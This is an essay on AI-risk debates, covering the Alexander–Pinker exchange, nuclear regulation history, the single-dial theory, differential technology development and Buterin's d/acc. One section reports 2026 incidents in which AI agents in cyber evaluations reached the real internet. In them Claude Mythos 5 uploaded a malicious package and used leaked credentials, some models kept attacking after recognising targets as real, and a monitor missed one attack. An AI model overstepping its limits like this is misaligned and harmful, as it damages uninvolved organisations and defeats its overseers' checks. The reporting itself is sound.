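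Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument needs only the common-sense claim that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last. The models best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasting, often without special training. He adds that Pinker has doubted further progress since 2019, when AI could not add two trophies and one, and that AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. He sees no good reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level.

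Alexander has the stronger argument about mathematics, because a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment. But someone designing a virus or a drone has to test it, so Pinker's point about experiments still holds, and it resembles the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe. It suggests that a dangerous AI would need time, laboratories and probably human help, all of which would give people some chance to notice. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical commentary, also describes Pinker as treating AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard. Alexander expects people to voluntarily hand over the control that this dependence gives them. Companies are already giving AI agents access to many systems, so the safeguard may not last.

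### AI agents that broke into outside systems

Several incidents in 2026 are relevant to the tests, because AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, from January.

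In all four, Anthropic was testing whether Claude could break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. As is normal for such tests, Anthropic had also turned off the hacking safeguards it includes in released models.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that the model tried to find money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened an account on the main public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

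Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation by rerunning the model from points in the record with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but continued the attack in most reruns. A third, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed this was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

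These agents acted on their own in that they worked for ten hours or more without human guidance and chose methods nobody had suggested. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. It blames recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the model continue. Anthropic has an interest in a mild verdict, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

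The incidents are therefore poor evidence for Pinker's second condition, a goal of killing people, and for the concealment in his third. They are better evidence that harm doesn't always stay local, since the malicious package reached organisations with no connection to the test. None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, so they provide little evidence about the worst case.

Sceptics consider such events ordinary security failures. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that the important failure was in containment, and that the basic methods of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a similar lesson from an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal. Korman thinks the real danger is mundane, and that AI companies make it worse by focusing on a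 future "machine god".

They are largely right about prevention. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But isolation is not much use for an agent whose job is to work on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models got out of an environment meant to hold them. Containment would have to work much better against a superintelligence, which could look for flaws that no human had found.

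Learning from small failures partly worked. In a simulation of one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious, and the company took about seven months to discover the January break-in. One of its new monitors would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 attack because it read the model's reasoning and treated the targets as simulated.

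## Whether caution about one technology slows the others

Even if superintelligence differs from other technologies as much as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, politicians might be unable to treat it differently. Voters and legislators may take a warning about AI as a warning about technology in general, and support rules that also slow work on reactors, medicines and housing. An optimist's campaign against superintelligence, however carefully worded, would then damage the causes they care about most.

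### The single-dial theory

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer who thinks AI may well kill everyone, reconstructed this argument in 2023. He admires both Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, and was puzzled that they had answered warnings about AI with arguments he considered very poor. He guessed that they thought politics had a single dial. Turning it up lets people build houses, run experiments and start businesses without asking permission. Turning it down prevents some accidents and job losses, but also means fewer houses, less energy and slower science.

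On this theory, the ideal policy would encourage progress nearly everywhere, with a narrow exception for anything that could cause extinction, but politics is too crude to make that exception. Campaigning for it would slow progress in every field, and the resulting AI rules would protect established companies without guarding against the main danger. Anyone who wants progress should therefore, on this theory, praise all of it in public and choose arguments for their effect on progress overall, whether or not they are correct.

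Mowshowitz found a precedent in the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Robin Hanson proposed allowing small groups to infect themselves deliberately and then isolate, so that fewer people would fall ill at once. Cowen replied that in practice this would mean letting the virus spread unchecked, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". Much of the later debate was indeed between people who wanted more restrictions of every kind and people who wanted fewer. But Mowshowitz notes that advice about masks, surfaces and outdoor meetings slowly became more sensible, because some people kept supporting useful precautions while opposing useless ones.

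He thinks the theory is too simple but contains a lot of truth. If such a dial existed, he would turn it up about as far as it could go, despite his fear of AI, because a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about AI too. He would much prefer two dials, one for AI and one for everything else. People who saw progress in housing, energy and medicine might feel less need to gamble on AI.

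Mowshowitz therefore offered the other side some bargains. People worried about AI could campaign harder for housing, energy and science, while Cowen and Andreessen focused on the same subjects and declined to discuss extinction. In a second bargain, they could rely more on persuading AI companies and officials, and less on mass campaigns, in exchange for private support. They could also stop asking for a slowdown if developers spent about as much on safety as on making AI more capable. One reader doubted that anyone could keep the second bargain, since a mass movement against AI might arise whether or not safety researchers wanted it.

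Other readers rejected the theory. One pointed out that societies had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping the rest of technology. The same reader said officials gave blunt messages about Covid because they wrongly assumed the public could not follow anything subtler. They told people that masks didn't work, when they could have said masks were scarce and hospitals needed them first. Another reader thought the theory was partly self-fulfilling, because politics will have only one dial if enough people act as though it does. The theory may also support the opposite conclusion from Andreessen's. A society that could not distinguish a reactor from a doomsday machine would be in great danger as its inventions became more powerful, and might be wise to turn the dial down.

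### What Cowen has argued

Cowen's published reasons differ from the ones Mowshowitz guessed. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. He thinks people who keep arguing about doom talk themselves into believing in it, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together. He supports AI safety research and has funded some of it, but he wants America to "take the plunge" because he thinks the stability of recent decades is ending anyway and waiting might let China take the lead.

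Uncertainty of this kind is a good reason to distrust any detailed story about the future, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, because many different stories could end that way. If 50 extinction scenarios each had a 0.2% chance of happening, and only one of them could happen, the total chance of extinction from them would be 10%.

A month later, Cowen criticised a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI executives and researchers, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, he predicted that such language would put AI in the hands of national security officials, who would insist that American AI must always be superior. He thought this was an argument for accelerating AI research. The single-dial theory, by contrast, predicts that warnings lead to restrictions. Both could happen in different parts of a government,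 but if Cowen is right, campaigners should worry more about speeding up AI than about holding back technology in general.

Cowen has more recently challenged people who fear AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he has received from them is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Such advice is a fair test of whether they understand how fast AI is improving, but it can't test their fear of extinction, since no investor would be alive to collect the profits.

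### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

Critics of AI regulation cite nuclear power more often than any other example. American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998) reports that utilities had ordered none since 1978 and had cancelled more than 100, including every reactor ordered after 1973.

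The decline began before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which many people blame for it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine by the end of September 1974, as they ran short of money and expected to sell less electricity. Before the 1973 oil crisis, demand had grown by about 7% a year, which doubles it in ten years. At 2.5% a year, doubling takes 28 years, so a utility that had ordered a reactor for the 1980s might not need it until much later. The World Nuclear Association represents the industry and has reason to blame regulators, but its *Nuclear Power in the USA* says that no new construction began between 1977 and 2013, largely because gas seemed cheaper and earlier projects had run late.

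Reactors also became far more expensive. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* compares "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. In 2010 dollars, these rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after Three Mile Island. Plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s construction often took 150 to 200 months.

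Safety rules contributed to this in a particularly wasteful way because regulators often applied new requirements to half-built plants. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) explains why changing a half-built plant is so expensive. An engineer can easily design a beam with a hole for a pipe, but if builders have already installed the beam, they may have to cut it, strengthen it or redesign the pipes while other crews wait. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, staff recorded the exact location of every foot of safety-related wire. Some new rules were overdue, though, because early designers had not considered earthquakes or tornadoes.

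Estimates of regulation's share of the increase vary. The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% rise in costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the costs of one standard design into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase from 1976 to 1987. New safety rules explain part of this, because engineers had to revise designs and document the changes, but poor planning and low morale also contributed. In a survey at six plants, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials.

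The same researchers examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, in more detail. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interfering directly with construction. The Institute for Progress presents this as the minimum share of the whole plant's cost increase that was due to regulation. But the direct costs of containment were 3–4% of the total, and the figure leaves out the effect of safety rules on design, so the share for a whole plant could be higher or lower than 30%.

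If safety rules inevitably made reactors unaffordable, costs should have soared wherever governments regulated them. Pielke's figures for other countries, also in 2010 dollars per kilowatt and without interest, show otherwise:

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 (1960s) | Nearly $11,000 (completed after 1979) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (most begun by the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
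| South Korea | About $3,500 (begun in 1972) | $1,800–2,100 (begun 2008–2013) |
| China | About $5,200 (begun in 1987) | About $1,300 (most recent) |

France built its first large series of reactors in 65 to 90 months each, with only modest cost increases. Pielke thinks the successful countries built the same design repeatedly, concentrated decisions in a few organisations and rarely changed requirements halfway through, and that this is why they did well. American utilities bought dozens of designs from four competing manufacturers, so builders learned little from one plant that they could use on the next.

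These comparisons rely on disputed data. South Korea's figures come from its state utility and have not been independently audited. Much of the evidence for the other countries comes from a study of 349 reactors by three researchers, two of them at the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power. The institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* concludes that costs have been fairly stable worldwide since the mid-1980s. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, argue that the study uses data selectively and object to its use of overnight costs.

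Overnight costs leave out interest, which matters most when construction is slow. A utility that spends a total of $5 billion in equal year-end instalments and pays 8% interest will owe about $5.9 billion if construction takes five years and $7.9 billion if it takes 12. So overnight costs make slow projects look cheaper than they were and understate the harm done by any rule that caused a delay.

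The American record therefore supports the claim that rules can do great damage to the technology they govern, especially if regulators keep changing them during construction. But even under ideal rules, utilities would have built far fewer reactors than they had planned, because demand had fallen short. A critic of AI regulation can reasonably cite this history to ask for stable requirements that apply only to future models, but it is a much weaker argument against having requirements at all.

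### Whether nuclear caution spread to other technologies

For the single-dial theory to be true, rules about reactors must also have held back technologies unrelated to nuclear power. But companies introduced personal computers, mobile phones and genetically engineered drugs while the American nuclear industry stagnated. The theory's defenders could reply that these would have arrived sooner in a more permissive society, which is hard to disprove.

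It is easier to check whether rules on different technologies tightened at the same time. In the United States around 1980 they moved in opposite directions, so one general level of caution could not have set them all. Congress freed airlines to choose their own fares and routes in 1978 and removed many controls on railways and road haulage in 1980. Over the same period, which included the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators became much stricter about reactors. Even within aviation, Congress made it easier to start an airline but kept strict safety rules for aircraft.

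A court case provides better evidence that caution about one technology can spread to others. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs reactors in Maryland persuaded a federal court that the Atomic Energy Commission had to take environmental reviews more seriously. The ruling affected 88 reactors, according to Pielke. But the law behind it, the National Environmental Policy Act, applied to every federal agency, so the case also encouraged stricter reviews of roads, pipelines and, decades later, solar farms. It thus helped to slow many projects outside nuclear power, including some that environmentalists wanted.

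The dispute had this effect because Congress had written one law for all kinds of projects. Judges have much less room to extend a law to housing or medicine if it covers only the most powerful AI models. Campaigners who want to avoid slowing other technologies should therefore prefer specific laws to a general duty to prove that new technologies are safe.

Rules on different technologies can also multiply at the same time because they have a common cause. The United States created agencies for the environment, workplace safety and consumer products between 1970 and 1972, when the public was worried about pollution and accidents in general. That general worry produced all three agencies, though someone looking back might think that caution about one technology had spread to the others.

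Recent American policy has again moved in opposite directions, this time on nuclear power and AI. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up the licensing of new reactors, and Holt (2026) notes in *Nuclear Energy* that the act also encourages nuclear exports. Meanwhile, concern about AI has grown and states have begun to regulate it. According to the Belfer Center, AI's demand for electricity has even helped nuclear power, with Microsoft seeking to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island to supply its data centres.

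### Restrictions that stayed narrow

In biology, people have several times restricted a small part of a field while the rest kept growing. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. They recommended, for example, that some experiments use bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

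The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them within a few years as experiments continued without a disaster. The guidelines hardly slowed the field. The biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976, its scientists helped to make human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved the product in 1982. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the federal government, halting the riskier experiments for several months and then passing its own safety law. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

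The international ban on biological weapons, in force since 1975, is also narrow. It forbids countries to develop or stockpile such weapons but lets them study dangerous microbes for medicine and defence. The ban did not hold back medicine, and vaccine research and biotechnology have grown enormously since. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

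Human cloning became a public issue in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep called Dolly. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning babies. Britain's 2001 law forbade anyone to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, but scientists could still get a licence to study them. Researchers went on to clone cats, dogs and monkeys, and the number of American babies born each year through in vitro fertilisation and related methods rose from about 20,000 in 1996 to more than 90,000 in 2021. The US House of Representatives voted twice to ban cloning embryos for research as well, but the Senate never agreed.

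Genetically modified crops are a less encouraging case. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but the scandal damaged trust in food regulators just as modified crops reached European shops. European governments approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. Distrust apparently spread from one food to another, but it did not spread to medicine. Europeans kept using insulin made by genetically modified bacteria.

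These cases are strong evidence that it is politically possible to restrict one technology without slowing others, but weaker evidence that AI rules would be equally harmless. Few companies had money at stake in recombinant DNA in 1975, and almost nobody makes a living from human reproductive cloning. A limit on the most powerful AI models would affect some of the world's largest companies and the industries that depend on those models.

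### Safety as part of progress

Jason Crawford, founder of the organisation Roots of Progress, argued in 2023 that safety is one of the achievements of progress, like wealth and health, and that technology's supporters are wrong to regard it as the enemy. The first cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation. People usually made such inventions safer only after somebody had died. Crawford welcomes the modern habit of testing first, and thinks it is rational for people to demand more safety as their lives become longer and more comfortable.

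Crawford also thinks safety culture has done serious harm by stunting nuclear power, delaying life-saving treatments and stopping useful clinical trials. Opponents of new technology have long used safety arguments to fight it. In the 1820s, before passenger locomotive service had begun, one British critic of the railways hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. Crawford wants to reform safety culture without abolishing it.

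Crawford's political advice is nearly the opposite of what the single-dial theory recommends. He argues that people are already worried about AI, so enthusiasts who deny the risks will lose credibility and legislators will adopt someone else's plan, which might resemble nuclear regulation. He thinks enthusiasts would do better to propose something like the gradual testing of self-driving cars, which lets companies keep working while they learn. One reader objected that this advice is useless to people who think AI will probably kill everyone, because no ordinary benefit could compensate for that. Crawford answered that he was writing for enthusiasts inclined to dismiss every concern.

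Crawford and Cowen belong to the progress movement, which studies why science and the economy advance and how to speed them up. Its members agree with longtermists that the Industrial Revolution was enormously good for humanity. But they worry mostly that progress will stall, while longtermists worry more that a new technology will end it. A person who thinks progress is fragile will see any campaign against a technology as dangerous. Longtermists tend to expect rapid progress anyway, largely because of AI, so they see less harm in slowing part of it.

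The value of faster growth also depends on how long civilisation will last. Cowen once estimated, half jokingly, that it had 700 or 800 years left. Over 500 years, an economy that grows by 3% a year ends up about 130 times larger than one that grows by 2%, so on Cowen's estimate faster growth is extremely valuable. If civilisation could last for billions of years, the growth rate matters much less, because growth at present rates must eventually stop. Hanson calculated that 10,000 years of it would multiply the economy by 10²⁰⁰, but our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Over billions of years, surviving matters far more than getting rich a few centuries sooner, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

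Crawford takes a longer view than Cowen and hopes civilisation will last for billions of years, but he disagrees with longtermists for other reasons. He gives more weight to people now alive than to people who might exist in the future, and he distrusts arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous future population. He also suspects that more knowledge and wealth may be the best protection against catastrophe. Longtermists and members of the progress movement can still agree on many policies, such as testing AI before release and making it easier to build reactors.

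### How to test the theory on AI laws

The August 2026 argument over AI regulation included a modern version of the single-dial theory. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that people distrust AI companies mainly because they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Sacks feared that AI models would have to wait for a regulator's approval, as drivers do at an American licensing office. Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite many food safety rules. This shows that an industry can thrive under regulation, though we don't know how many restaurants the city would have without those rules.

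New York gave Baker's side an example in July, when it became the first state to pause construction of very large data centres. Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #41*, sorts the week's news into "Up Wing" (for progress) and "Down Wing" (against it), and puts the one-year pause in the second group. He evidently finds AI safety harder to place, because he lists a proposal for AI safety standards under a third heading, "Which Wing Things?". The pause would support the single-dial theory only if warnings about dangerous AI helped to cause it. If New Yorkers were mostly worried about electricity bills, they might have wanted the pause without any warnings about extinction.

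A survey experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show half of a random sample a warning about extinction from AI and the other half an unrelated text, then ask everyone whether they support data centres, reactors, gene therapy and self-driving cars. With 1,000 people in each group, a drop in support from 60% to 55% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. If the warning reduced support only for data centres, it would be harming AI's own industry. If it also reduced support for gene therapy, the evidence for the single-dial theory would be much stronger. The experiment could not show whether the effect lasts or changes any laws.

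The AI transparency laws that Amodei's company supported in California, New York and Illinois will provide a slower test. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's at about the same time. New York's law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

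Researchers could count the new restrictions that these states place on unrelated technologies over the next few years and compare the trend with that in similar states. If the number rose from ten to 16 in the three states and from ten to 15 in three others, at most one of the six extra restrictions could be spillover. The comparison states would have to be equally cautious to begin with, since California regulated heavily long before it regulated AI.

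Early signs suggest that governments can regulate AI without becoming more cautious about everything else. In 2025 California passed its AI law and also exempted many urban housing projects from environmental review. New York's governor ordered a new nuclear plant in June 2025 and signed the state's AI law in December. Illinois ended its ban on large new reactors in January 2026 and passed its AI law the same year. These are only three states, and any effect on the wider culture may take years to appear.

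Researchers could test whether the laws hold back AI itself by comparing developers just above New York's revenue threshold with those just below it. If the larger ones released models much later, or if companies split up to avoid the rules, the laws would be doing more harm than their supporters expect. Researchers could also count how often officials change the requirements while a model is in training, because similar changes did so much damage to reactor projects during construction.

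## Whether dangerous technologies can be slowed while others advance

Even if voters and legislators can single out one technology, someone still has to slow it down without losing the benefits of the others. The proposal most often put to worried optimists is to speed up technologies that protect people and delay those that endanger them, so that the protective ones arrive first. Bostrom named this "differential technological development" in 2002, but the idea is much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that the followers of the ancient Chinese philosopher Mo Zi may have been the first to try it. They urged rulers not to attack their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege.

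### From Bostrom's suggestion to a general principle

Bostrom thought a technology with large commercial potential was "probably impossible to prevent", at least if it needed no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanomachines could be fatal. He still thought governments and funders could influence how fast technologies develop and in what order. For example, they could pay for vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and delay research into biological weapons.

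Bostrom also counted superintelligence as protective. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would shorten the period when dangerous nanomachines existed without defences. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, replies that superintelligence would make that period worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He wonders whether people call a technology protective mainly because of what they happen to fear at the time, and in 2002 nanotechnology caused more public alarm than AI.

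In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the suggestion into a principle for governments, charities and companies. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. The table applies their categories to energy and AI.

| Kind of technology | What it does | In energy | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power | Superintelligence |
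| Safety | Changes the risky technology to make it less harmful | Carbon capture | Methods of giving an AI good goals |
| Defensive | Reduces the danger without changing the risky technology | Sea walls | Computers that an AI can't break into |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits at less risk | Solar power | Narrow AI for particular tasks |

The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Sandberg imagines a world in which people invented vaccines before making long sea voyages, which could have spared the Americas epidemics. A protective technology that arrives late may also work badly. In the 1960s the American government began fitting nuclear weapons with locks against unauthorised use, but the armed forces resented them and may have set the codes to all zeros.

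Cryptographers are already following the principle. A powerful quantum computer could break most of the codes that protect today's communications, so cryptographers have designed new codes to resist it. The American standards agency published the first three in August 2024, before anyone had a quantum computer able to break the old ones.

This case is unusually easy because everyone could foresee the danger. By contrast, when the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radio waves in the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers later used it to design a bomber that radar could hardly detect. Sandberg thinks dangers are easier to predict when they follow from what defines a technology, as with the atomic bomb, or when the technology improves in small steps.

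Sandbrink and colleagues present their principle as a way to generate options that governments should then examine more broadly. They have also become more open to stopping a technology. They originally wrote of delaying risky technologies, but the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), also mentions halting them.

### Buterin's d/acc

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) turns the principle into a political programme he calls "d/acc". The *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He is very uneasy about slowing any part of technology, because the parts depend on one another. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the best direction. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praises the essay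 for combining ideas that people often think conflict.

Buterin describes four kinds of defence. Physical defence includes shelters, satellite internet and anything else that helps people live without long supply chains. He expects the collapse of those supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Biological defence includes air filters, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that local facilities can make. Cyber defence protects computers and money when everyone can agree who the attacker is. "Info-defence" covers cases where people disagree about that, such as arguments over misinformation. One of his examples is Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post on the social network X if users from across the political spectrum find the correction helpful.

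In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines how such defences might stop a pandemic in 2042 without an imposed lockdown. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry testers that detect the virus in a single breath. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve this to 1.5. If 60% of infected people then stay at home and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.6. An outbreak of 1,000 cases would produce about six new cases in the tenth round of infection, compared with 59 million without these defences.

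Buterin wants defence to be decentralised because he thinks the people in charge are often a source of danger. He cites Covid-19, which may have come from government-funded research and which the World Health Organization was slow to recognise as airborne. He also thinks good defences make free societies easier to maintain. Switzerland can give its regions a lot of power partly because mountains make it hard to invade. On an open plain, people may accept a strong ruler in exchange for protection, and that ruler may stay in power indefinitely.

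The 2023 essay offered little to anyone who expected superintelligence soon. Critics told Buterin that his programme might work over half a century, but that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He called this the most compelling argument against the essay and acknowledged that he had proposed no specific way to "slow down the bad". In January 2025 he suggested two ways to do so.

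The milder one is legal liability, which would let people harmed by an AI sue its users, the companies that offer it or its developers. Buterin prefers to start with users, because liable users would demand tools that follow their instructions. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm, which would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security. Liability is flexible, whereas he thinks fixed thresholds become outdated. A Californian bill of 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within months a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had trained an excellent model for about $6 million. But nobody could sue after human extinction, and armies can usually ignore the threat of a lawsuit.

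If liability isn't enough, Buterin would build the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Every industrial AI chip would need weekly approval from three international bodies. The approval would cover all chips or none, so that no government could exempt its own army. Phones and laptops would be unaffected.

This plan is hard to reconcile with decentralisation. Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by withholding approval, and it could resume only when all three approved. That is sensible if the main danger is extinction but alarming if it is tyranny. Buterin's defence is that everyone would be under the same limit, whereas other plans would let one country get ahead and then impose limits on its rivals.

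The pause would also lose its effect as methods improved. Suppose better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. Developers could then make up for a 90% cut in about two years, and a 99% cut in about four. Progress in methods might itself slow down if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. Buterin calls both of his proposals temporary stopgaps, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. They are meant to gain time for building defences.

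### Buterin and Verdon

In 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on a podcast run by Andreessen's firm, a16z. They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, the risks of concentrated power, and how open-source software and decentralisation affect who benefits (a16z, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, 2026).

They had already written about most of these questions, and they agree on more than their labels suggest. Both want faster progress in most fields and distrust central control. Buterin thinks American regulators are far too slow to approve drugs, and complains that medical ethics gives more weight to 20 deaths in a trial than to 200,000 deaths caused by delay.

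Verdon and Buterin disagree about whether decentralisation is enough. Verdon and his coauthor expect competition between many developers to produce good results. Buterin thinks that if attack is easier than defence, spreading AI widely leads either to catastrophe or to a protector who takes power permanently. He also objects that this approach offers no good protection against AIs, rather than any human group, ending up in control. That possibility troubles Verdon less, since e/acc's stated principles include no particular loyalty to biological life.

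Buterin is also more sceptical of military technology. He asks whether accelerationists who are enthusiastic about American weapons assume that America will always be on the right side.

### Smarter people as a protective technology

If smarter researchers could make superintelligence safe, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, human enhancement would be a protective technology. In 2002, Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies worth pursuing "as vigorously as possible". This plan is attractive to transhumanists because it uses a technology they already wanted to protect against the most dangerous one.

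Unfortunately, embryo selection is slow, since a child conceived in 2027 would not start work as a researcher until about 2050. If every child gained the 2.5 IQ points that it now offers, and scores kept their usual spread, the share scoring above 160 would roughly double, from about one in 32,000 to one in 16,000. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that with near-complete knowledge of the relevant genes, choosing among ten embryos could add 11.5 points, which would multiply the share by nearly 20. Methods that enhanced adults would be much faster, but nobody has shown that they could produce gains of this size.

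Buterin is more interested in connecting people to machines. He proposes building AI as a tool now, then using virtual reality, muscle sensors and brain–computer interfaces to connect it more and more closely to people, until humans and AI together form the superintelligence. CryptoSlate quotes him as suggesting that people might eventually upload their minds, which he calls "the ultimate d/acc for physical security".

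Brain interfaces could help people who are already adults, which avoids the 20-year wait, but they are still mainly a medical technology. In 2023 a team at Stanford decoded a paralysed woman's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute, against about 160 in ordinary conversation. This was a major improvement for her, but a healthy person would communicate faster by talking.

Even a good interface might leave the human as the slowest part. Suppose a tenth of a task still needs human thought and an AI does the rest 100 times faster than a person could. The whole task would then go about nine times faster, while a rival without the human would go 100 times faster. Buterin argues that societies where humans insist on giving the orders would lose to societies where they don't. The same pressure would apply to his combination of humans and machines unless the human part also became much faster, or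 a rule restrained the rivals.

By late 2026 many forecasters expected AI to match the best human experts in most fields by around 2030, while others thought 2040 more likely. Even in 2040, most children conceived in 2027 would still be in school. Enhancement is therefore a poor substitute for a long ban on superintelligence, though it could be pursued during one, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. The ban would have to last for decades, far longer than Buterin's pause. Some of the cleverer people might also use their abilities to do harm, as Persson and Savulescu feared.

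### Whether technology sets its own course

Some people think the proposal is futile because technology develops regardless of what anyone prefers. Sandberg discusses a careful version of this view, Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture". According to the conjecture, unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide.

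The conjecture does not specify when a technology will arrive. Charles Babbage designed mechanical calculators in the nineteenth century, but one of his large engines was not completed until 1991, although engineers of his own time could probably have built it. Technologies can also remain marginal after they become possible, as supersonic airliners have. If timing depends so much on money and interest, people can change the order in which inventions arrive even if they can't prevent any of them forever.

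Solar power is a good example of people deliberately speeding up a technology. Buterin attributes its success to decades of effort by engineers, companies and governments worried about the climate, and denies that it was inevitable. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number sold has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Governments that subsidised early buyers made later price cuts come sooner.

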